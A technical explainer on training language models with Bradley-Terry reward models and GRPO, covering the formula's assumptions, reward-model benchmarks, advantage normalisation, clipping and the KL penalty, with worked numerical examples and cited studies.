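The reward model can also pick up a bias that the judge doesn't have. If good answers in the dataset tend to be long, length helps predict the winner, and the model may rely on length instead of quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness, giving length and formatting as examples, and attributes it partly to compressing many different judgments into one number. A single number also doesn't show how reliable it is, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that GRPO treats all the scores in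 a group alike.

### What the formula assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton give one set of conditions under which the formula is exact. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's score and chooses the answer with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between a rater's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The share of raters who choose A is then $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

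This account doesn't fit an AI judge well, because a single model labels every pair and there is no population of raters whose biases could follow a distribution. A soft label expresses the model's probabilities for two tokens, and these may not follow the Bradley-Terry curve. The formula may still describe the labels well, but this needs to be checked on data.

The formula also puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, which rules out cycles. Suppose the judge picks one of three principles at random for each comparison, much as in Constitutional AI, and always follows it. The principles rank three notes as follows:

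| Principle | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be friendly | A | B | C |
| Be brief | B | C | A |
| Be specific | C | A | B |

Note A beats B under two of the three principles, B beats C under two, and C beats A under two. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three notes the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, although each comparison has a clear favourite. Munos and colleagues raised this objection to the formula in 2023. How much it matters depends on how often judges' preferences form cycles in practice. Sun, Shen and Ton derived every label from a single score, so their experiments can't show how often this happens.

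The third assumption, that all labels come from one population with shared standards, often fails when the raters are people. If 60 per cent of raters prefer brief notes and 40 per cent prefer detailed ones, the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of brevity, the same gap it would learn if every rater mildly preferred brief notes. Training on these scores then rewards the policy for writing brief notes for everyone.

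In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people usually judged each pair, on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Their agreement on direction and strength was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair, and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three differed widely and the 22 per cent whose average was zero. This raised the kappa to 0.878. The cleaned data fit the Bradley-Terry model much better, but partly because the filter removed the disagreements that the model can't represent.

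An AI judge may give more uniform labels than a group of people. The Bradley-Terry formula would then fit the labels better, but this uniformity would not make them a more accurate record of anyone's preferences.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton defend the Bradley-Terry model on different grounds. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need accurate probabilities, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the best answer at the top. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages a correct order even if the assumptions behind its probabilities are wrong, but so do other methods.

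Their alternative is a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The log-odds of that prediction serve as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models and labels with simulated errors. The classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less as errors became more frequent. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

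This result may not favour the classifier in the pipeline, even though AI judges often disagree with people on far more than a tenth of pairs, because the experiments differ from the pipeline in several ways. Both methods worked on fixed representations of the text, whereas developers normally train the whole language model. The simulated errors fell mostly on close pairs and had no systematic direction. The researchers judged each reward model by best-of-N sampling with 500 candidates, without any reinforcement learning.

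A correct order guarantees less in this pipeline than in best-of-N sampling, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while GRPO also uses the distances between them. In the group from the first section, with scores of 1.2, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6, the second answer lies 0.2 above the mean, so the update makes it more probable. Replacing every score $r$ with $e^r$ preserves the order and gives 3.32, 1.49, 0.82 and 0.55. The mean is now 1.54, the second answer lies below it, and the update makes that answer less probable. With enough training, both versions might lead to the same best answer, but the policy changes differently along the way, and the KL penalty may stop it at different points.

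### Comparisons or ratings

Raters can also grade each answer on its own, and a regression model can learn to predict the grades. Researchers had struggled to tell which approach was better because comparison datasets and rating datasets contained different prompts and answers, so Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of data for the same ones. Annotators rated the helpfulness of two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and by how much. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training the comparison models.

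All the models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. The ordinary version uses only which answer was preferred. The margin version subtracts the preference's strength, from 1 to 3, from the gap between the two answers' rewards before computing the loss, so a stronger preference requires a wider gap to reach the same loss. The scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, which has the same effect as repeating stronger preferences more often in the data.

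| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7% |

Regression and the scaled Bradley-Terry model performed about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the choice between them matters less than using all the information in the annotations. Ratings and comparisons also complemented each other. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still leaned towards one of them 45.5 per cent of the time. The best result came from training on ratings first and comparisons second.

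The researchers used human annotators and trained their policies with PPO, REINFORCE and direct preference optimisation, so their study shares only the reward model with this pipeline. The finding about preference strength probably still applies, since hard labels from an AI judge discard the same kind of information. Soft labels use that information to set a target for the reward gap, while the scaled loss only gives some pairs more weight. Evidence for building preference strength into the loss is mixed. According to Lambert, Meta used the margin version for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

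### How developers test a reward model

The basic test uses pairs that the reward model hasn't trained on and counts how often it gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. If the AI judge labelled the test pairs too, a reward model that has learned the judge's preference for longer answers will do well on the test because of it. Testing on human labels, or on answers with a known error, can expose this bias.

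Shared bias may also affect public benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgments by GPT-4. The two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other on three groups of difficult pairs labeled by humans. The Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three groups where GPT-4 supplied the correct answers. The researchers suggest that it had learned to predict GPT-4's judgments, which would inflate its overall score.

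Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from previously unpublished real conversations. For most prompts, the reward model has to score the correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance to the question and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Models that did well on the original benchmark scored about 20 points lower on this one. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent overall but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions.

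A sixth category, Ties, tests the size of the gaps between scores. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score them all above any wrong one. It should also separate right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates the right answers from each other. Otherwise a policy could gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a mistake. Ordinary accuracy can't detect this fault, but it would affect GRPO's updates.

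### Does test accuracy predict the trained policy?

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it chooses answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The relationship was much weaker with reinforcement learning. The same researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from a supervised fine-tuned model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation reached on the same data. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly improved on the starting model.

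Policies did worse when they and the reward model started from different models, even if both descended from the same pretrained model, and when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own starting model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. In this pipeline, that means building the reward model from the same supervised fine-tuned model as the policy. The judge can still come from another model family, because it only supplies the labels.

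With GRPO, how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models and the same kind of starting policy. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the trained policies' quality, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 per cent. A benchmark probably predicts more when it covers the abilities the policy will later be assessed on. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier introduced a benchmark designed to predict results after RLHF, and its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with those results.

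One reason for the weak link is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do much more harm than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses this mathematically for policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect for a limited stretch of training. Training also moves the policy away from answers that score below its average, so a wrong score in that range usually does no harm unless the answer is among the best.

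Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the policy often writes a mediocre note and rarely an excellent one. Even when scored correctly, the mediocre note may be above average, so training makes it more common and can stall there for a long time. If the reward model scores it too low, the policy moves on to the excellent note sooner. The proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt. In experiments with three families of language models, measures that accounted for an error's likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy, but Shang and colleagues found that the correlation could still be weak.

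Accuracy is also weak evidence of why a reward model prefers an answer. Lai and colleagues trained one policy against each of two judges that write out their reasoning and use no Bradley-Terry score. The judges' accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but on other tests one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. On the three benchmarks, the judge used to train the policy that collapsed had given unsound reasons for 37 to 62 per cent of its correct choices, against 20 to 40 per cent for the other judge. This is a single pair of training runs, and another AI model assessed the reasons. A Bradley-Terry model gives no reasons to inspect, so unsound grounds for its preferences would be harder to find before a policy is trained against it.

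A reward model can rank a fixed set of test answers well yet give nearly identical scores to the answers in a GRPO group. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happened with an 8-billion-parameter judge that was highly accurate on the fixed test set. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the answers in each group more clearly and trained the best policy in the comparison. Developers can check for this before a full run by sampling a few groups from their policy and looking at the spread of scores within each group.

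## How GRPO turns scores into training updates

Shao and colleagues set out a GRPO training step in this order:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. It assigns that advantage to every token in the answer.
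6. It multiplies the advantage by a ratio showing how far the token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the answer, and clips the ratio so that one batch can't move the policy too far.
7. It subtracts a KL penalty for distance from the reference model.
8. It adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the result.

### A worked group

Suppose the policy writes four notes asking the neighbour to keep her dog quiet, and the reward model scores them 3, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 1. The squared differences from the mean are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22.

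| Note | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1.63 | More probable |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | No direct push |
| Third | 0 | −1 | −0.82 | Less probable |
| Fourth | 0 | −1 | −0.82 | Less probable |

Leaving aside length and the KL penalty, each note moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

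where $A_i$ is its advantage. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises the note's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The second note's probability may still change, because all four notes depend on the same parameters.

A note's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. In a group of four, a note that scores 1 gets an advantage of 1.73 if the other three score 0, but an advantage of 0 if they also score 1. Whenever all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and only the KL penalty affects the policy.

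### The full objective

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, k_{i,t}\Big\}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

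$$k_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \ln u_{i,t} - 1, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $J_i$ is its contribution to the objective, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $r_i$ is its score. The answer's $t$-th token is $y_{i,t}$, and the tokens before it are $y_{i,<t}$. The current policy is $\pi_\theta$, the version that generated the answers is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts $x$ and groups of answers sampled from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty $k_{i,t}$.

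Clipping removes the incentive to keep moving a probability that has already moved far in the intended direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token from the first note has become 1.3 times as probable, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 1.63 = 2.12 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 1.63 = 1.96. The minimum is 1.96, and it doesn't change if the ratio rises further, so its gradient is zero. If a token from the third note has become 1.3 times as probable, the minimum is the unclipped term, −1.06. Its gradient is not zero, so the update can still lower the token's probability.

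*DeepSeekMath* updated the policy once after each round of sampling, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of DeepSeek's reasoning model, split each round's 8,192 answers into 16 batches and updated the policy on each in turn, so the policy had already changed before the later batches. The first stage of R1's training used $\varepsilon = 10$, because a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens, although a high one can make training unstable. The ratio can then rise to 11 before it is clipped, and the lower limit of −9 never applies.

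Clipping may matter little when training starts from a capable model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested simpler alternatives to PPO, using reward models fitted to human preferences. PPO clipped the loss less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and removing the clipping slightly improved the results.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over an answer's tokens. The third and fourth notes both have an advantage of −0.82, but if the third has 50 tokens and the fourth has 200, each token of the third is weighted four times as heavily. GRPO therefore discourages each token less in a long, poor answer than in a short one. *DeepSeek-R1* instead gives the objective with one ratio for the whole answer and no division by length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, warns that three common software libraries produce different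 results from the same GRPO recipe because they combine token losses differently by default.

### What GRPO removes from PPO

PPO uses the same clipped ratio but computes advantages with a value model, which uses the prompt and the answer so far to predict the reward still to come. PPO typically keeps the policy, reference model, reward model and value model in memory, while GRPO needs only the first three.

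Long reasoning makes the value model's task especially hard. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward because the model writing it may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

DeepSeek's researchers compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. The result depended on a PPO setting called $\lambda$, which controls how much the advantages rely on the value model's predictions for the rest of the answer rather than the reward the answer received. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$ was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO when it was 1.0.

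When $\lambda$ is 1.0, the value model only supplies a baseline to subtract from the actual reward. The group mean does the same in GRPO, so the similar results are unsurprising. They support GRPO as the algorithm that needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, but they are not evidence that it finds better policies than well-tuned PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues saw the same pattern outside mathematics. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue with PPO, the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1.0 to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0.

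GRPO can work without a value model. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with scores from a learned reward model raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on school maths problems. Accuracy also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent on a set of Chinese problems from outside the training data.

Without a value model, GRPO needs the policy to generate several answers to each prompt, whereas PPO can work with one. Each training step for R1 used 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

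The other drawback of GRPO is that it doesn't identify which part of an answer earned the score. Suppose the best of the four notes also contains an unnecessary complaint about the neighbour's parking. Every token of that complaint gets the same advantage of 1.63 as the friendly greeting. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of methods in which language models learn from their own outputs, describes assigning credit to particular tokens as extremely difficult under this scheme. Over many groups, the complaint will become less likely if notes that contain it tend to score lower than notes that don't, but this takes far more answers than direct feedback on the sentence would.

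Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of a mathematical solution. They normalised the scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to whole answers doesn't supply scores for individual steps.

Losing token-level credit may be harmless for short answers. Ahmadian and colleagues compared a method that treats the whole answer as one action with a similar method that treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for it. On summaries, the whole-answer method won 70.7 per cent of comparisons and the per-token method won 70.4 per cent. On dialogue, the whole-answer method led by 1.5 points with one base model and by 3.0 with another. The dialogue answers averaged fewer than 50 tokens in the one setting where the paper reports lengths, so the result may not hold for long answers.

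### Leave-one-out REINFORCE

A close relative of GRPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), compares each answer with the mean of the other answers in its group:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big)$$

For scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives advantages of 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. These are the differences from the group mean multiplied by 4/3, so RLOO's advantages differ from GRPO's mainly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Lambert explains that leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. RLOO also normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and does not use clipping.

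Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO clearly beat PPO when GPT-4 judged the answers. With four answers per prompt, RLOO's summaries won 77.9 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's reference summaries, against 67.6 per cent for PPO. On dialogue with the Llama model, the win rates were 64.1 per cent for RLOO and 32.0 per cent for PPO. PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong, or GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers. The study doesn't include GRPO and predates most work on it.

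### Why the missing zero does no harm

If $c(x)$ is the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt, it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean:

$$\big(r_i + c(x)\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(r_1 + c(x), \dots, r_G + c(x)\big) = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the scores' differences from their mean or their standard deviation, so scores of 103, 101, 100 and 100 give the same advantages as 3, 1, 0 and 0. PPO's value model would have to learn the constant for each kind of prompt. Until it did, PPO could treat every answer to a prompt as good, or every answer as bad, because the reward model's scores for that prompt were all high or all low.

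Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 between two scores means a 95 per cent probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, while a gap of 0.03 means only 50.7 per cent. Yet scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give the same advantages as 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, so the division can magnify noise in the scores.

### How the KL penalty acts on a token

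If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty $k$ is 0.19. If the probabilities are reversed, it is 0.31, and if they are equal, it is zero. The average of $k$ over the tokens that the policy writes equals the KL divergence.

PPO usually subtracts its penalty from the reward at each token. Shao and colleagues instead put the penalty directly into the objective, which keeps the advantages simple to calculate. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that subtracting penalties from the reward may discourage long answers, because the penalties add up over the answer.

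The placement also changes what the penalty does. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters both the value of $k$ for a token and how often the policy writes that token. Differentiating $k$ captures only the first effect. For an answer treated as a single unit, the average result is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's answers.

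The difference is easiest to see in the push on a single token's log-probability. In GRPO, the penalty pushes it down by

$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)$$

If training raises a meaningless token's probability from one in a million to one half, GRPO's KL penalty pushes against it with a strength just under 0.04, using the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*. That push can't exceed $\beta$, however unlikely the token is under the reference model. The usual penalty pushes by $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 0.52 here and has no upper limit. GRPO's penalty therefore protects less against strings of rare tokens than the standard RLHF formula suggests.

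In the other direction, GRPO's push can become very large. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the upward push is $49\beta$, compared with $3.9\beta$ for the usual penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper on a later DeepSeek model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such cases. The model's developers multiply $k$ by the ratio $\rho$, which corrects the gradient for each token.

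Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested several versions of the penalty while training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Training was stable with GRPO's version, but subtracting the ordinary log-ratio from the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, produced models that did better on maths and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. *What Broke & Why* concludes that GRPO's penalty barely restrains the policy even at a reasonable $\beta$. That may be too strong, since Tang and Munos found in small simulations that the penalty did pull the policy towards the reference model, only more slowly. Shah and colleagues used RLOO and rewarded correct answers, so their experiments don't show how the choice of penalty affects how much a policy exploits a learned reward model.

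### The policy that training settles on

For the usual RLHF objective, the best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two answers, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of producing one rather than the other by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. If the judge prefers note A to note B 75 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.10. With $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds of producing A rather than B are then three times the reference model's. A smaller $\beta$ makes this multiplier larger, and for any given $\beta$, a wider gap has a larger effect than a narrow one.

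Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO combines the scores with the reference model differently. They looked for stationary policies, which further updates would leave unchanged. Let $\bar{A}(y)$ be the average advantage of answer $y$ when the stationary policy writes the rest of the group. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so their equation simplifies to

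$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

for every answer that the policy still writes. The average advantage of such an answer must be less than $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$, training therefore shifts probability until even the policy's best answers barely beat its average one.

Poor answers keep more probability than an exponential formula would imply. An answer with an average advantage of −0.5 ends up with 1/13.5 of its reference probability, whereas an exponential factor of $e^{\bar{A}/\beta}$ would reduce it by a factor of about 270,000 before rescaling. The difference comes from the reversed divergence. Tang and Munos derived a policy of the same form for ordinary rewards, and their simulations converged to it instead of the usual optimum.

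In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, so the better answer always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart the scores are. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this reward term matches the one in Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Munos and colleagues that works from pairwise preferences. But in this pipeline the preferences come from Bradley-Terry scores, so they can't form cycles.

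Suppose there are only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, and the reward model always scores $a$ higher. Writing $p$ for the reference model's probability of $a$, groups of two lead to

$$\pi(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \beta + \sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + 4\beta p}\right)$$

This is at least $1 - \beta$ whenever $p$ is above zero. If the scores were random, so that $a$ scored higher only some of the time, $\beta$ in this formula would become $\beta/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that $a$ scores higher minus the probability that $b$ does. A fitted reward model gives a particular answer the same score every time, so $\gamma$ is 1 even when the judge found the two answers almost equal.

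In very large groups, the group's standard deviation approaches the standard deviation of all the scores the policy's answers would receive, $\sigma$. Dividing by it has the same effect on the stationary policy as keeping the raw score differences and using a penalty weight of $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on one answer, $\sigma$ shrinks and the penalty weakens. For two answers, the result is

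$$\pi(a) = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 p + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 p(1-p)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

which is at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$. The gap has cancelled here too, although with three or more answers the relative sizes of the gaps would matter.

The following table shows the results of these formulas for $\beta = 0.04$ and a reference model that writes the better answer 20 per cent of the time.

| Score gap | Usual RLHF optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
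|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.3% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 75.3% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

When two answers' scores differ by only 0.01, the usual objective barely changes the policy, while GRPO makes it almost certain to produce the better-scoring answer. A slight bias towards longer notes could therefore have a large effect whenever two notes are otherwise equal. Even if the reference model wrote the favoured note only once in a thousand attempts, GRPO with groups of two would eventually raise its probability to 96 per cent.

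These results describe where training would end, and a real run may stop long before that. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, treat each answer's probability as freely adjustable and report no experiments with language models. They also assume a fixed reference model, whereas R1's developers replaced theirs with the latest policy every 400 training steps, which let the policy move further from its starting point each time.

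Leaving out the division by the standard deviation and correcting the gradient of the KL penalty bring GRPO close to the usual RLHF optimum. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes both changes, although its rewards come from rule-based checks and from a judge that follows a rubric for each prompt. Without the division, the scale of the scores affects training. A developer using a Bradley-Terry model has to choose $\beta$ to suit that scale, because doubling every score has the same effect on the final policy as halving $\beta$.

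## Why dividing by the group's spread magnifies noise

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, or spread, so any group with unequal scores produces advantages of the same overall size, whether the reward model's scores differ widely or hardly at all.

### Two groups with the same advantages

The four notes to the neighbour scored 3, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose another prompt asks for a thank-you card to a colleague, and the policy's four cards score 1.03, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00.

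| | Notes | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.03, 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mean | 1 | 1.01 |
| Spread | 1.22 | 0.0122 |
| Advantages | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Probability that the best beats the worst | 95% | 51% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best card has only a slightly better than even chance of being preferred to the worst. GRPO still raises the best card's probability as strongly as the best note's. If the cards are almost equally good, the choice between them matters little, but the update also changes parameters that the policy uses for every other prompt. A small error in the reward model can then have a large effect on training.

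Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, show why by splitting each score into the answer's true quality $f_i$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variance of the scores is roughly the variance of true quality, $V$, plus the variance of the errors, $\tau^2$. The advantage then has two parts:

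$$A_i \approx \frac{f_i - \bar f}{\sqrt{V + \tau^2}} + \frac{\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{V + \tau^2}}$$

Error accounts for a share $\tau^2/(V+\tau^2)$ of the advantages' variance. Suppose the true qualities vary as much as the scores in the table, and errors add $\tau^2 = 0.01$ to the variance in each group. The error's share is then 0.7 per cent for the notes, where $V$ is 1.5, and 98.5 per cent for the cards, where $V$ is 0.00015.

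In a batch containing just these two groups, error would account for about half of the total squared advantage. Without the division, it would account for only 1.3 per cent, because the large differences between the notes would outweigh the errors in both groups.

Errors from details such as an unusual synonym or an extra comma tend to cancel over many answers, but a bias does not. If four cards are equally good but the reward model adds 0.01 for length to the two longer ones, dividing by the group's spread gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Without the division, they would be 0.005, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.005.

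### The least informative prompts get the least restraint

Dividing the scores by a spread of $s$ also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, as if the raw scores had a penalty weight of $\beta s$ instead of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.04$, that weight is 0.049 for the notes and 0.00049 for the cards. The penalty is therefore a hundred times weaker, relative to the raw scores, for the cards, where the scores are least informative about quality.

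If training reached the usual RLHF optimum with $\beta = 1$ and undivided scores, it would multiply the odds of writing the best note rather than the worst by 20, and the odds of writing the best card rather than the worst by 1.03. Dividing by the spread makes both multipliers 11.6. This calculation holds the spread fixed, but the spread shrinks during a real run.

### What happened when researchers removed the division

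Li and colleagues tested GRPO with and without dividing by the group's spread, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled eight answers to each, and set the KL weight to 0.001.

The scores came from Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*, a reward model built on Llama 3. Nexusflow doesn't state in the model card whether people or an AI judge labelled the training pairs. Like this pipeline, the experiment used GRPO with a Bradley-Terry style reward, and it may also have relied on AI labels.

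This reward model's scores are noisy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, it scored the correct answer in a pair above the wrong one 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best reward model tested managed 69 per cent. Both answers in each pair came from the same language model, as all the answers in a GRPO group do. But the questions tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, so the 62 per cent figure may not apply to general chat.

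| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative-writing win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, and the figures here correct for length and formatting. GPT-4o judged both, so the gains reflect an AI judge's opinion. The intervals around the two creative-writing figures overlap slightly. Li and colleagues also removed the division by the group's spread from two versions of GRPO that reward diversity. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the creative-writing win rate rose by 6.6 points in one version and fell by 0.9 in the other.

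These results favour leaving out the division when the scores are noisy, but they don't prove that noise was the reason. Removing the division also changes the size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty, and the penalty wasn't adjusted to compensate.

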